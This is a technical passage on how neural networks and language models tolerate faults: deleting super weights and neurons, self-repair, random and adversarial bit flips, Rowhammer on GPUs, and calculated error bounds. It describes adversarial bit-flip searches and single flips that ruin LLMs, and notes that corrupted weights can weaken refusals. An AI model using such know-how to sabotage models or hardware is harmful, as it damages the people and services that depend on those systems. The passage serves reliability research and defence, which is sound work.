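Multiple-choice tests miss this because they only compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers. Suppose damage cuts the probability of the right answer from one in 100 to one in a billion, and the probability of each wrong answer from one in 1,000 to one in ten billion. The right answer is still the most probable option, so the score does not change, but the model would almost never write it.

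### One weight, or four neurons

The most extreme results come from deleting single weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one weight from Llama-7B, which has nearly seven billion. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on one collection of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2 per cent.

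Yu and colleagues call such a parameter a super weight, and most of the models they examined had no more than three. In Llama-7B, it multiplies an already large input to produce an enormous value, which the running total carries through all the later layers. Removing it makes the model more likely to produce common filler words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model gave its highest probability, 9 per cent, to "the".

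In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models with known super weights. ARC-Easy consists of four-choice science questions, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
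| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

OLMo-7B's score on the science questions was misleading, because it fell only moderately even though the model's ability to predict text had collapsed.

Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the two largest weights from each of five other models and found no effect. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon is not universal, but the test can't establish that, because the five models may have super weights that it did not delete. Super weights are distinguished by the values they produce, and the one in Llama-7B was not the largest weight in its model.

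Other studies have found small critical sets using different methods. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports dramatic losses after changing fewer than one parameter in two million, which would be at most 3,500 in a model with seven billion. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues removed neurons from 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to make perplexity at least ten times worse, and often far worse than that. Three models with about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven tasks tested. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing evenly among all its tokens would give a perplexity of only about 256,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

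The neurons in these sets can cover for each other. A Llama model with one billion parameters had four critical neurons and a perplexity of 17.9. Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 |

Removing neurons one at a time, or stopping at three, would have revealed nothing alarming. Performance seemed to be degrading gradually, but it collapsed when more neurons were removed. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes similar collapses in models that handle both images and text, although removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

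Retraining can repair most of the damage from removing even a super weight. A forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and then training a small correction to a single row of weights. The correction restored about 93 per cent of the lost performance without simply relearning the missing weight.

### Tolerant of most deletions, ruined by a few

These results are consistent with the evidence that large networks tolerate a great deal of deletion. Most weights contribute one small term to a large sum, like the connections in the averaging network described earlier, so losing some of them hardly changes the total. A large model can contain billions of these weights and a handful of super weights, which are more like the one working connection in the copying network.

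Random tests will then nearly always suggest that the network is fault-tolerant. Deleting 7,000 of Llama-7B's weights at random has about a one in a million chance of removing the super weight. If the network fails only when a whole set of weights or neurons is removed, random tests are even less likely to find that set. Deleting 10 per cent of all neurons at random removes all four neurons in a particular set about once in 10,000 draws.

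When a single weight in Llama-7B fails, the model's risk stays almost the same if the weight is chosen at random, but the model becomes close to useless if an adversary chooses it.

Ranked tests can also miss the most damaging removals, because their results depend on how the ranking is done. Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons from each of three large models according to two common measures of importance, and perplexity rose only modestly. When neurons were ranked differently, removing as few as three ruined the same models. The first two rankings alone would have made the models look robust. A ranked test can prove that a network is fragile, but if it finds no damaging set of neurons, one may still exist.

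### Parts that make up for a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. They measured how each removal changed the logit of the model's most likely answer, which is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. When they removed a layer near the middle, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts during training, so this recovery cannot be explained by practice with missing parts.

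Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair effect for single attention heads in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied too much between tokens for an engineer to rely on it for any particular input. For some tokens, later parts of the model did not compensate for the missing head, and for others they overcorrected, so that the model did better without it.

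Removing a head can lower the score of the right answer by less than the head contributed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a later part following a fixed rule explains this more simply than a reserve that switches on when something breaks. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score, a later part always subtracts half of whatever that head contributes, and the rest of the network adds 2. The total is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. Without the head it is 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2, even though the later part follows the same rule in both cases.

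To test whether later components act as a reserve that switches on or follow a fixed rule, the researchers weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. A reserve should show a jump at some point, while a fixed rule should give a straight line. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later components examined responded roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main signal. This is fairly strong evidence that those components follow a fixed rule, but the researchers had chosen all 81 for their connection with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

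Compensation also seems to weaken with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six models from the Pythia family sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the name to reduce direct support for the answer by 0.5 logits. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered. A large part of the difference came from heads that lower the answer's score in the intact model. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had much less suppression that could be reduced to compensate.

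The comparison shows that an engineer can't test a small model and assume that a larger version will cope equally well. It isn't enough to conclude that large models are more fragile in general, because it covers one narrow task and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. McCourt and colleagues found that larger models tolerated faults better when they had been trained with faults, which the Pythia models had not.

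Ranking parts by deleting them one at a time can also underrate backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They looked unimportant when deleted one at a time from the intact model, but ranked near the top once the three main heads were gone. A sensible test therefore measures importance again after each deletion instead of relying on the initial ranking. Testing every pair of heads is possible in GPT-2 small, which has only 10,296 pairs, but a large model has too many neurons to test every pair.

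Accuracy scores can also understate the damage to a network when newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressed models kept about the same accuracy while many individual answers changed. If damage makes ten out of 100 answers wrong and corrects ten others, the score stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. Comparing the damaged and intact networks answer by answer reveals these changes without extra testing.

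### Zero is not always a neutral value

Deleting a neuron sets its output to zero, a value it may never take in normal use. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 or 12, and the next neuron adds this to another input z, which is −5 or 5, and to a bias of −11. The sum is z − 1 or z + 1, so it always has the same sign as z. Replacing the first neuron's output by its average, 11, leaves a sum of z and changes no decisions. Replacing it by 0 gives z − 11, which is always negative. Deletion therefore makes the information carried by the neuron look essential, although the network needs only a constant in its place.

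Part of the damage from deleting a super weight comes from losing the enormous value it produces, which is the same for every prompt. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored that value, the model regained about 42 per cent of the accuracy it had lost.

Setting a component's output to zero can also understate the damage from removing it. Transformers add up their components' outputs and rescale the total before producing a final output, so removing one contribution can enlarge all the others. In a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found an attention head that supported the right answer, yet setting its output to zero sometimes raised that answer's score.

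Instead of setting a removed component's output to zero, researchers often substitute its average output or its output on another input. Ahmad and colleagues point out that each substitute removes a different amount of the signal, and that the amount varies from prompt to prompt, so results from different methods are not directly comparable. A fault-tolerance test should use the value that the faulty hardware would deliver. A dead connection delivers zero. Substituting the average would be equivalent to deleting the neuron and then correcting the biases in the next layer, which a failing chip does not do. But if the chip can detect the fault and supply a stored average, the milder test of substituting the average is appropriate.

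## Testing a network by flipping bits, at random and by choice

Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which changes a small weight only slightly, but flipping one of its bits can make it enormous. A network that passes every deletion test may therefore still fail when one bit flips, and whether it fails depends on how the memory encodes numbers as well as on the network.

### What one flip does to a number

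The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For most bit patterns, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction)

In FP16, 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the value by only about 0.0005. The exponent field of 1.5 holds 01111, and flipping its top bit gives 11111, which FP16 reserves for infinity and "not a number". Because 1.5 has a nonzero fraction, it becomes "not a number", and so does every sum that includes it.

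Many networks store their weights as eight-bit integers (INT8) and multiply them by a shared scale. In the usual encoding, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The integer 5 is 00000101, so flipping its top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123.

| Stored value | Format | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | FP16 | Last fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| 0.5 | FP16 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
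| 0.5 | FP16 | Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 0.5 | FP16 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 1.5 | FP16 | Top exponent bit | not a number |
| 3 | FP16 | Top exponent bit | about 0.00003 |
| 5 | INT8 | Last bit | 4 |
| 5 | INT8 | Top bit | −123 |

Ko and colleagues work out how much a bit flip changes a weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by twice its size, and flipping a fraction bit changes it by at most half its size. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, depending on the bit's position. Each factor is the square of the one before, up to 2¹²⁸ for the top bit. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same factor, so it cannot change the weight by more than its own size.

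Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2, and for such weights the top exponent bit is 0, so flipping it makes the weight larger. The other high exponent bits are usually 1. In BF16, for example, a weight of 0.01 has the exponent field 01111000. Flipping any of the four 1s shrinks the weight, and flipping one of the last three bits multiplies it by at most 16. Of the weight's 16 bits, only the top exponent bit is really dangerous, and flipping it turns the weight into about 3 × 10³⁶. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that particular exponent bits account for the worst damage in 16-bit models.

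Eight-bit integers have no comparable bit. The scale is normally set so that the largest weight in a group is stored as 127, so flipping the top bit changes a weight by slightly more than the largest weight in its group. This is still a serious error for a weight near zero, and it tends to be larger when one scale covers a whole matrix than when each row has its own. Even so, *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that a single flip in a network with quantized weights caused no visible loss of accuracy 99 per cent of the time.

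### Running a random test

To simulate random faults, an engineer first chooses a bit error rate. In each trial, the engineer flips every stored bit with that probability, runs the damaged network on test examples, records the score, and restores the original weights before drawing a new set of flips. The list of bits that can flip should match the fault map. Some important numbers are easy to leave out, such as the scales of an eight-bit network, where one wrong scale changes every weight in its group.

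Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so two runs of an intact model can give different answers. Huang and colleagues made their models always choose the most probable token, so that any change in the answer had to come from the fault. Their software for injecting faults added only about 10 to 15 per cent to the running time, so nearly all of a test's time is spent running the model. The experiments in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which tested models for reasoning and for writing code at several bit error rates, still took 3,200 GPU-hours.

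The choice of score matters as much for bit flips as for deletions. The same study ran the generated programs against automated tests, which show whether the code works, not just whether it looks plausible. Corrupted weights can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which neither accuracy nor perplexity measures.

The mean is a poor summary of the trials. If 99 trials end with a perplexity of 25 and one ends with 6,442, the mean is 89, which is far from every result. The engineer should report the whole distribution, or at least the median, the worst result and the share of trials beyond a stated limit.

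Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in both the weights and the intermediate results of models stored in BF16, running 100 trials at each error rate. ResNet-50, an image classifier, kept its accuracy up to a rate of 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁸ most runs were reasonably accurate, but accuracy collapsed in some, and at 10⁻⁷ it was near zero in most runs. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, was already noticeably worse at 10⁻¹⁰, and at 10⁻⁹ it did no better than guessing in any trial.

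They suggest that the transformer's structure makes language models more fragile, because a single corrupted value can spread to many tokens and persist through the layers. But size alone could explain most of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so the same error rate flips about 300 times as many bits. ResNet-50 has about 40 flipped bits in its weights at an error rate of 10⁻⁷, while the Llama model has about 130 at 10⁻⁹. If one flip in 16 lands on a top exponent bit, ResNet-50 has two or three dangerous flips and the Llama model has eight, so the language model isn't obviously more fragile per flip.

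### Rare collapses

Eight-bit models can survive far more flips, but they sometimes collapse. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They stored its main weight matrices as eight-bit integers and flipped each bit with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Most of the 500 trials ended close to the intact model's perplexity of 25. In 26 trials (5.2 per cent), perplexity rose above 100, which they counted as a collapse, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442.

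A short test could easily miss these collapses. If 5.2 per cent of trials end in collapse, the chance that 20 trials include none is 0.948²⁰, or about 34 per cent. It takes 57 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Even then, a single collapse is little evidence of how common collapses are. With 26 collapses in 500 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6 to 7.5 per cent.

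Liu and Chen then looked for the cause by narrowing down the flips from some of the collapsed trials step by step and replaying individual flips on the intact model. In some cases, one flipped bit was enough to cause the collapse. Flipping the top bit of a single weight raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to 2,480. A single flip also raised perplexity in two larger models, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

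These bits do so much harm because their weights multiply unusually large inputs. A neuron multiplies each weight by its input before adding the results, so a larger input magnifies any error in the weight. In the affected layer of OPT-125M, most inputs lay between about −0.2 and 0.2, but one reached about 6. An error in a weight that multiplies that input therefore changes the sum at least 30 times as much as the same error would with most other inputs. All three confirmed failures involved inputs among the largest 0.3 per cent in their layers. Super weights also multiply unusually large inputs, but removing them does damage because a large value is lost, whereas flipping these bits adds a large error.

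The collapse rate gives a rough idea of how many such bits exist. If flipping any one of k critical bits is enough to ruin the model, and each flips with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, the model collapses in a given trial with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ᵏ, which equals 5.2 per cent when k is about 180. The number may be lower, since some collapses may require several flips together. With 180 critical bits among the roughly 680 million tested, flipping one random bit per trial would take almost four million trials, on average, to hit one.

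Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same error rate.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Collapsed trials out of 1,000 | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The two models with about seven billion parameters had almost the same number of flips, yet one collapsed 34 times as often as the other. The exact ratio is uncertain because Llama-2-7B collapsed only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. An engineer can't infer a model's collapse rate from its size, so the model itself has to be tested.

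Comparing these figures with Ko and colleagues' results also shows how much the number format matters. Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 always failed with about 130 flips in its weights, while Llama-2-7B in INT8 survived more than 15 million in all but one trial. The models and tests differ, and Ko and colleagues also corrupted intermediate results, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold gap in the number of flips.

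Even a test of 1,000 trials can miss very rare collapses, since seeing none is still compatible with a collapse rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Much higher error rates ruin unprotected models every time. In *SANAI* (2026), unprotected language models did no better than guessing at every error rate tested, from 1 per cent up.

### How often real hardware makes such errors

The rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in Liu and Chen's tests is far above what memory normally produces. Ko and colleagues cite a two-year study of 15,000 AI accelerators in which each HBM2 memory device averaged 35 errors a month before correction, compared with 0.07 for ordinary DDR4 memory in another company's servers. If an HBM2 device holds eight gigabytes and each error flips one bit, 35 errors a month is a bit error rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for that month. Liu and Chen's rate is about half a million times higher, so it is best understood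 as a stress test or as a model of a chip run at very low voltage. But 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is within the range where Ko and colleagues saw BF16 language models fail, so errors at even the normal rate would matter if nothing corrected them.

Hardware detects most memory errors in a data centre. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 72 interruptions from memory errors that the hardware detected but could not correct. Such interruptions are expensive, but engineers at least know that something is wrong. Silent data corruption, in which the hardware returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, is harder to deal with. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis of Meta's data centres that found it on about one machine in 1,000.

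Large training runs provide more detailed evidence, because thousands of processors work on the same calculation for weeks. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked ByteDance's training jobs as they ran and found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, involving 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, quote similar figures from other companies. Google sees an event every one to two weeks in its clusters. Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and attributed about 1.4 per cent of these failures to silent corruption, which is also about one every eight days.

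The true rates are probably higher, because errors that go unnoticed aren't counted. Only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure, such as a loss that became "not a number". Repeating the calculation doesn't reliably expose a faulty processor. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues took 23 defective GPUs and replayed the workloads that had first revealed a problem. Some GPUs failed on every replay, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million. Standard diagnostic programs missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices.

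Testing a device only before it enters service is not enough. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before deployment, and about 40 per cent surfaced roughly a year after it. They attribute this to gradual wear in the circuits.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong calculations, not flipped bits in stored weights. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of their cases because error-correcting codes protected it. Lei and colleagues found one memory fault, in which a single bit of a saved intermediate value changed before the program read it back, and the error correction did not react. So a silent flip can happen in protected memory, but one case is too few to estimate how often flips affect weights.

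Wrong calculations during training can still damage the parameters, because training repeatedly adds small corrections to the weights and a wrong correction becomes part of the model. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, were the first to compare training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that an error in one local calculation can disrupt the whole training process, based on injecting errors while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Flipping bits in a finished network does not test the effects of errors during training, and the simulations by Tung and colleagues showed that it does not closely imitate a defective processor either.

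### Searching for the most damaging bits

Random trials rarely hit the worst bits of a large network, so a test for adversarial faults has to search for them. The usual search uses gradients, as training does. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Multiplying it by the change a flip would make to the weight gives an estimate of how much the flip would raise the loss. If the gradient is 0.02 and a flip would raise the weight by 3, the estimated rise in loss is 0.06. If the flip would lower the weight by 3, the estimate is −0.06, so the flip should reduce the loss slightly.

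One gradient calculation is enough to rank every bit this way. The search flips a highly ranked bit in a simulated copy of the network, then recalculates the gradients before choosing the next one, because each flip changes how sensitive the network is to flips in the other bits. The search stops when the network does no better than guessing, or after a set number of flips.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced this approach in *Bit-Flip Attack*. Their search found 13 bits, among the 93 million in the image classifier ResNet-18, that cut its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent when flipped. Guessing among the 1,000 categories would do as well. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

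Later studies found that even fewer flips could be enough. Yao and colleagues flipped bits in the memory of real machines and needed between 2 and 24 flips to reduce each of their networks to guessing. Their paper lists 12 architectures for images and speech, though *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) gives the same range for 11. According to Karamat and colleagues, the ResNet networks needed more than 20 flips, but MobileNet-V2, designed to be small, lost more than 75 per cent of its accuracy after two. They also describe a search on an eight-bit version of Llama 3 8B in which three flips reduced accuracy from 67.3 per cent to zero. *SBFA* (2025) reported near-zero accuracy after a single flip in several language models, with critical bits in many layers. One flip is the smallest possible fault, so later searches can't improve on that result, and these numbers are now mainly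 of historical interest.

The number of flips found by such a search is only an upper bound on the number needed, because a smaller set might also work. Suppose a network fails once its loss has risen by 15. Flipping bit A alone raises the loss by 3, and flipping B or C alone raises it by 2, but flipping B and C together raises it by 20. A search that always picks the most damaging next flip starts with A. If A adds 3 to any combination, the loss has risen by 5 after the search flips A and B, and by 23 after it flips all three. The search therefore uses three flips, although B and C alone would have been enough.

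Gradient estimates can also be wrong about individual bits, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and flipping a high bit is a large change. Liu and Chen ran a gradient search on eight unprotected language models, and it needed between 2 and 18 flips to push perplexity above 100. Three of these were the models in which they had confirmed a single bit that pushes perplexity above 2,000 when flipped. The search did not choose any of those three bits as its first flip.

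The result of a search also depends on the examples used to calculate the gradients, which bits the search is allowed to flip, and what counts as failure. Yao and colleagues noticed that flipping additional bits alongside the chosen ones sometimes made accuracy fall less.

### Testing chosen bits one at a time

Most searches choose bits that do their damage together, so their results reveal little about what each bit does alone. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested bits individually in three language models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They picked 64 bits per model with each of five existing methods, for a total of 960 tests. In each test they flipped one bit, then restored the original weights before the next.

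Before each test, they converted the affected weight matrix to eight-bit integers, flipped the bit and converted the matrix back to BF16. They gave the intact model the same conversion without the flip. They measured perplexity on a collection of text and accuracy on 1,140 four-choice questions from 57 subjects. Without a flipped bit, Llama answered 47.1 per cent of the questions correctly, Gemma 54.4 per cent and Mistral 64.1 per cent.

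In the table, DNL and 1-DNL choose bits without using any real text, and the other three methods use a small sample of it. PBS is Rakin and colleagues' search, and AB is the method that produced the three-flip result on Llama 3 8B. In each cell, the number before the slash is how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, and the number after it is how many cut accuracy by at least half.

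| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 1-DNL | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 |
| GDF | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| AB | 61 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 62 |
| PBS | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 44 |

Most of the chosen bits did little harm alone, partly because of how the methods work. PBS, for example, picks each bit for its effect on a network that earlier flips have already damaged. The results also depend heavily on the combination of method and model. AB found 61 bits that ruined Llama's ability to predict text but none in Gemma, where only PBS found any bits that did serious damage. An engineer who used only one method could easily have called Gemma safe.

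Llama looks much tougher than Mistral in the accuracy figures, largely because of the threshold, which counts flips that cut accuracy by half. Only one AB flip did this to Llama, while 62 different AB flips each did it to Mistral. Guessing gives 25 per cent, which is a drop of 47 per cent for Llama and 61 per cent for Mistral. A Mistral model reduced to guessing would therefore count as having lost half its accuracy, but a Llama model would not. Perplexity, which has no such floor, shows similar damage to both.

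Wang and colleagues also recorded which token each damaged model gave the highest probability. For 60 of the 64 AB flips in Llama, at least 90 per cent of these tokens were not A, B, C or D. For many damaged models, the top token was a newline. The multiple-choice score did not show this, just as it had not when whole layers were missing.

Other flips left the score almost unchanged but altered the answers. After at least 14 of the PBS flips in Llama, the model gave the same answer to more than half of the questions, usually "A", but lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the intact model answers "A", so some of these flips may only have strengthened an existing bias. Still, counting how often each answer occurs takes little effort and can reveal damage that the score does not show. The count does not catch all damage, since at least 31 PBS flips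 in Mistral cut accuracy by half or more without making any one answer dominant.

Wang and colleagues then tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Developers often build such a model by attaching an image-processing component to an existing language model and training the combination further. Three of the nine used Llama-2-7B, three a Gemma-2 model and three Mistral-7B. The researchers flipped the bits at the same positions as before, without searching again, although the further training may have changed the weights.

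Most of the language models' weak points remained in the models built on them. In every Llama-based model, all 64 AB flips cut accuracy on image questions by at least half, and 62 or 63 did so in the Mistral-based models. Only one flip did so in the Llama language model alone, but on that test a model that produced only blank lines could still score 25 per cent. The image questions removed that minimum score by asking for a written answer. In the Gemma-based models, only PBS found flips that cut accuracy by half, five or six in each.

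A model built on a public one may therefore inherit its single points of failure. Engineers can start by testing the original model's critical positions, which takes little effort, but further training might also create new ones that this experiment would not have detected.

The study cannot fully explain Gemma's better results. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Gemma may have fewer extreme values among its intermediate results, which would fit the cause Liu and Chen identified. Gemma-2-2B is also much smaller than the other two models, and the search methods may suit it less well. Wang and colleagues used one scale for each matrix, while Liu and Chen used a separate scale for each row, which usually makes the error from a flipped top bit smaller. The two studies' counts of critical bits are therefore not directly comparable.

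### A single flip on a real graphics card

Wang and colleagues simulated their flips in software, but Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that a single damaging flip is physically possible on a GPU. They used Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that can let one program disturb another's data, on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. Flipping one exponent bit in an FP16 weight reduced the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to below 1 per cent, in one case from 80 to 0.1 per cent.

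This attack has not been shown to work on every GPU. Lin and colleagues saw eight different bits flip on the A6000 but none on an RTX 3080 or an A100, and error-correcting memory would have repaired every flip they observed. They could test only a few cards, so the other two may have shown no flips because of the particular chips and test conditions.

Real hardware also limits which bits an attacker can change, so a worst-case search that may flip any bit in the network models a stronger attacker than one who depends on a few weak memory cells. This limit does not guarantee safety, since the search by Yao and colleagues needed no more than 24 flips even when it could choose only bits that their memory could actually flip.

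## Calculating how far damage can spread to the output

A calculated bound limits the damage that any fault in a stated set can do to the output, which is a guarantee that testing cannot give. Because the bound is often far above the actual damage, much of the research is on lowering it without losing the guarantee.

### One layer

Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.01 to an output of 1, and the network's decision changes if the output falls below 0.5. An adversary has to delete 51 neurons to change the decision, because deleting 50 leaves exactly 0.5. If each neuron instead fails independently with probability 0.1, the output falls by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The chance of losing 51 or more neurons is below 10⁻²⁴.

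Now suppose one neuron contributes 0.6 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.4 equally. The decision then changes if and only if the neuron contributing 0.6 is deleted, so random failures change it 10 per cent of the time. The average loss of output is still 0.1, but its standard deviation is now 0.18.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui give a general rule for such cases. They use sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the largest weight between the hidden layer and the output has size w, losing f neurons changes the output by at most f × w. Suppose the intact network is always within ε′ of the right output, and the user can accept an error of ε. The network then tolerates the loss of any f neurons as long as

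f ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

With 100 weights of 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, the rule gives 50 neurons, which is exactly right. It is less accurate when the weights differ, because it treats every weight as if it were the largest. With a margin of 0.7, the uneven network can lose any 25 neurons, because the large neuron and 24 small ones together contribute just under 0.7. The rule gives only one, since 0.7/0.6 is less than 2. Adding up the f largest weights, instead of multiplying the largest by f, removes this error and takes almost no extra computation.

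The margin ε − ε′ measures the network's spare accuracy. If a network has the fewest neurons that can achieve an error of ε, losing any of them raises its error above ε.

### Several layers

In a deeper network, an error in one layer passes through all the later ones. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound for this case uses the following quantities:

- L is the number of hidden layers. Layer l has N_l neurons, of which f_l are faulty.
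- w_l is the size of the largest weight on the connections into layer l, and w_{L+1} is the same for the connections into the output.
- K is the steepest slope of the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its sum. For the sigmoid K is 1/4, so changing the sum by 1 changes the neuron's output by at most 1/4.
- C is the largest amount by which a faulty neuron's output can differ from its correct value.

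The f_l faulty neurons in layer l change each sum in the next layer by at most f_l × C × w_{l+1}. The activation function multiplies this error by at most K. Each healthy neuron then passes its own error on, so the sums one layer further along can change by the total of all these errors times the next weight. Repeating this up to the output, and adding the contributions from every layer with faults, gives

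change in output ≤ C × Σ_{l=1}^{L} [ f_l × K^{L−l} × w_{L+1} × Π_{m=l+1}^{L} (N_m − f_m) × w_m ]

The product counts only healthy neurons, because C already limits the total error of a faulty one.

For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers of ten sigmoid neurons each, with weights of magnitude at most 0.2 between the hidden layers and at most 0.1 into the output. One neuron in each hidden layer fails and outputs 0, which changes its output by at most 1, so C is 1. The failure in the first layer changes each sum in the second layer by at most 0.2. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, each healthy neuron's output there changes by at most 0.05. The nine healthy neurons together change the network's output by at most 9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. The failure in the second layer adds at most 0.1, so the total change is at most 0.145.

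The next table shows how the design of the network affects the bound when only one first-layer neuron fails.

| Design | Largest change in output |
|---|---|
| Network as described | 0.05 |
| Activation function four times as steep | 0.2 |
| Weights between the hidden layers doubled | 0.1 |
| Second layer widened to 100 neurons, weights unchanged | 0.5 |
| Both layers widened to 100 neurons, all these weights cut to a tenth | 0.005 |

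Width therefore increases the bound only if the weights don't shrink to match. Each additional layer multiplies the error by up to K × N × w, which is 0.5 in this network. If the weights between layers were 0.8, the factor would be 2, and ten such layers could multiply the error by about 1,000.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui explain in an earlier report that gentler slopes and smaller weights have drawbacks. A neuron with a gentle slope distinguishes less sharply between inputs, and a network with small weights needs more neurons to reach the same output.

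### Arbitrary values and failed connections

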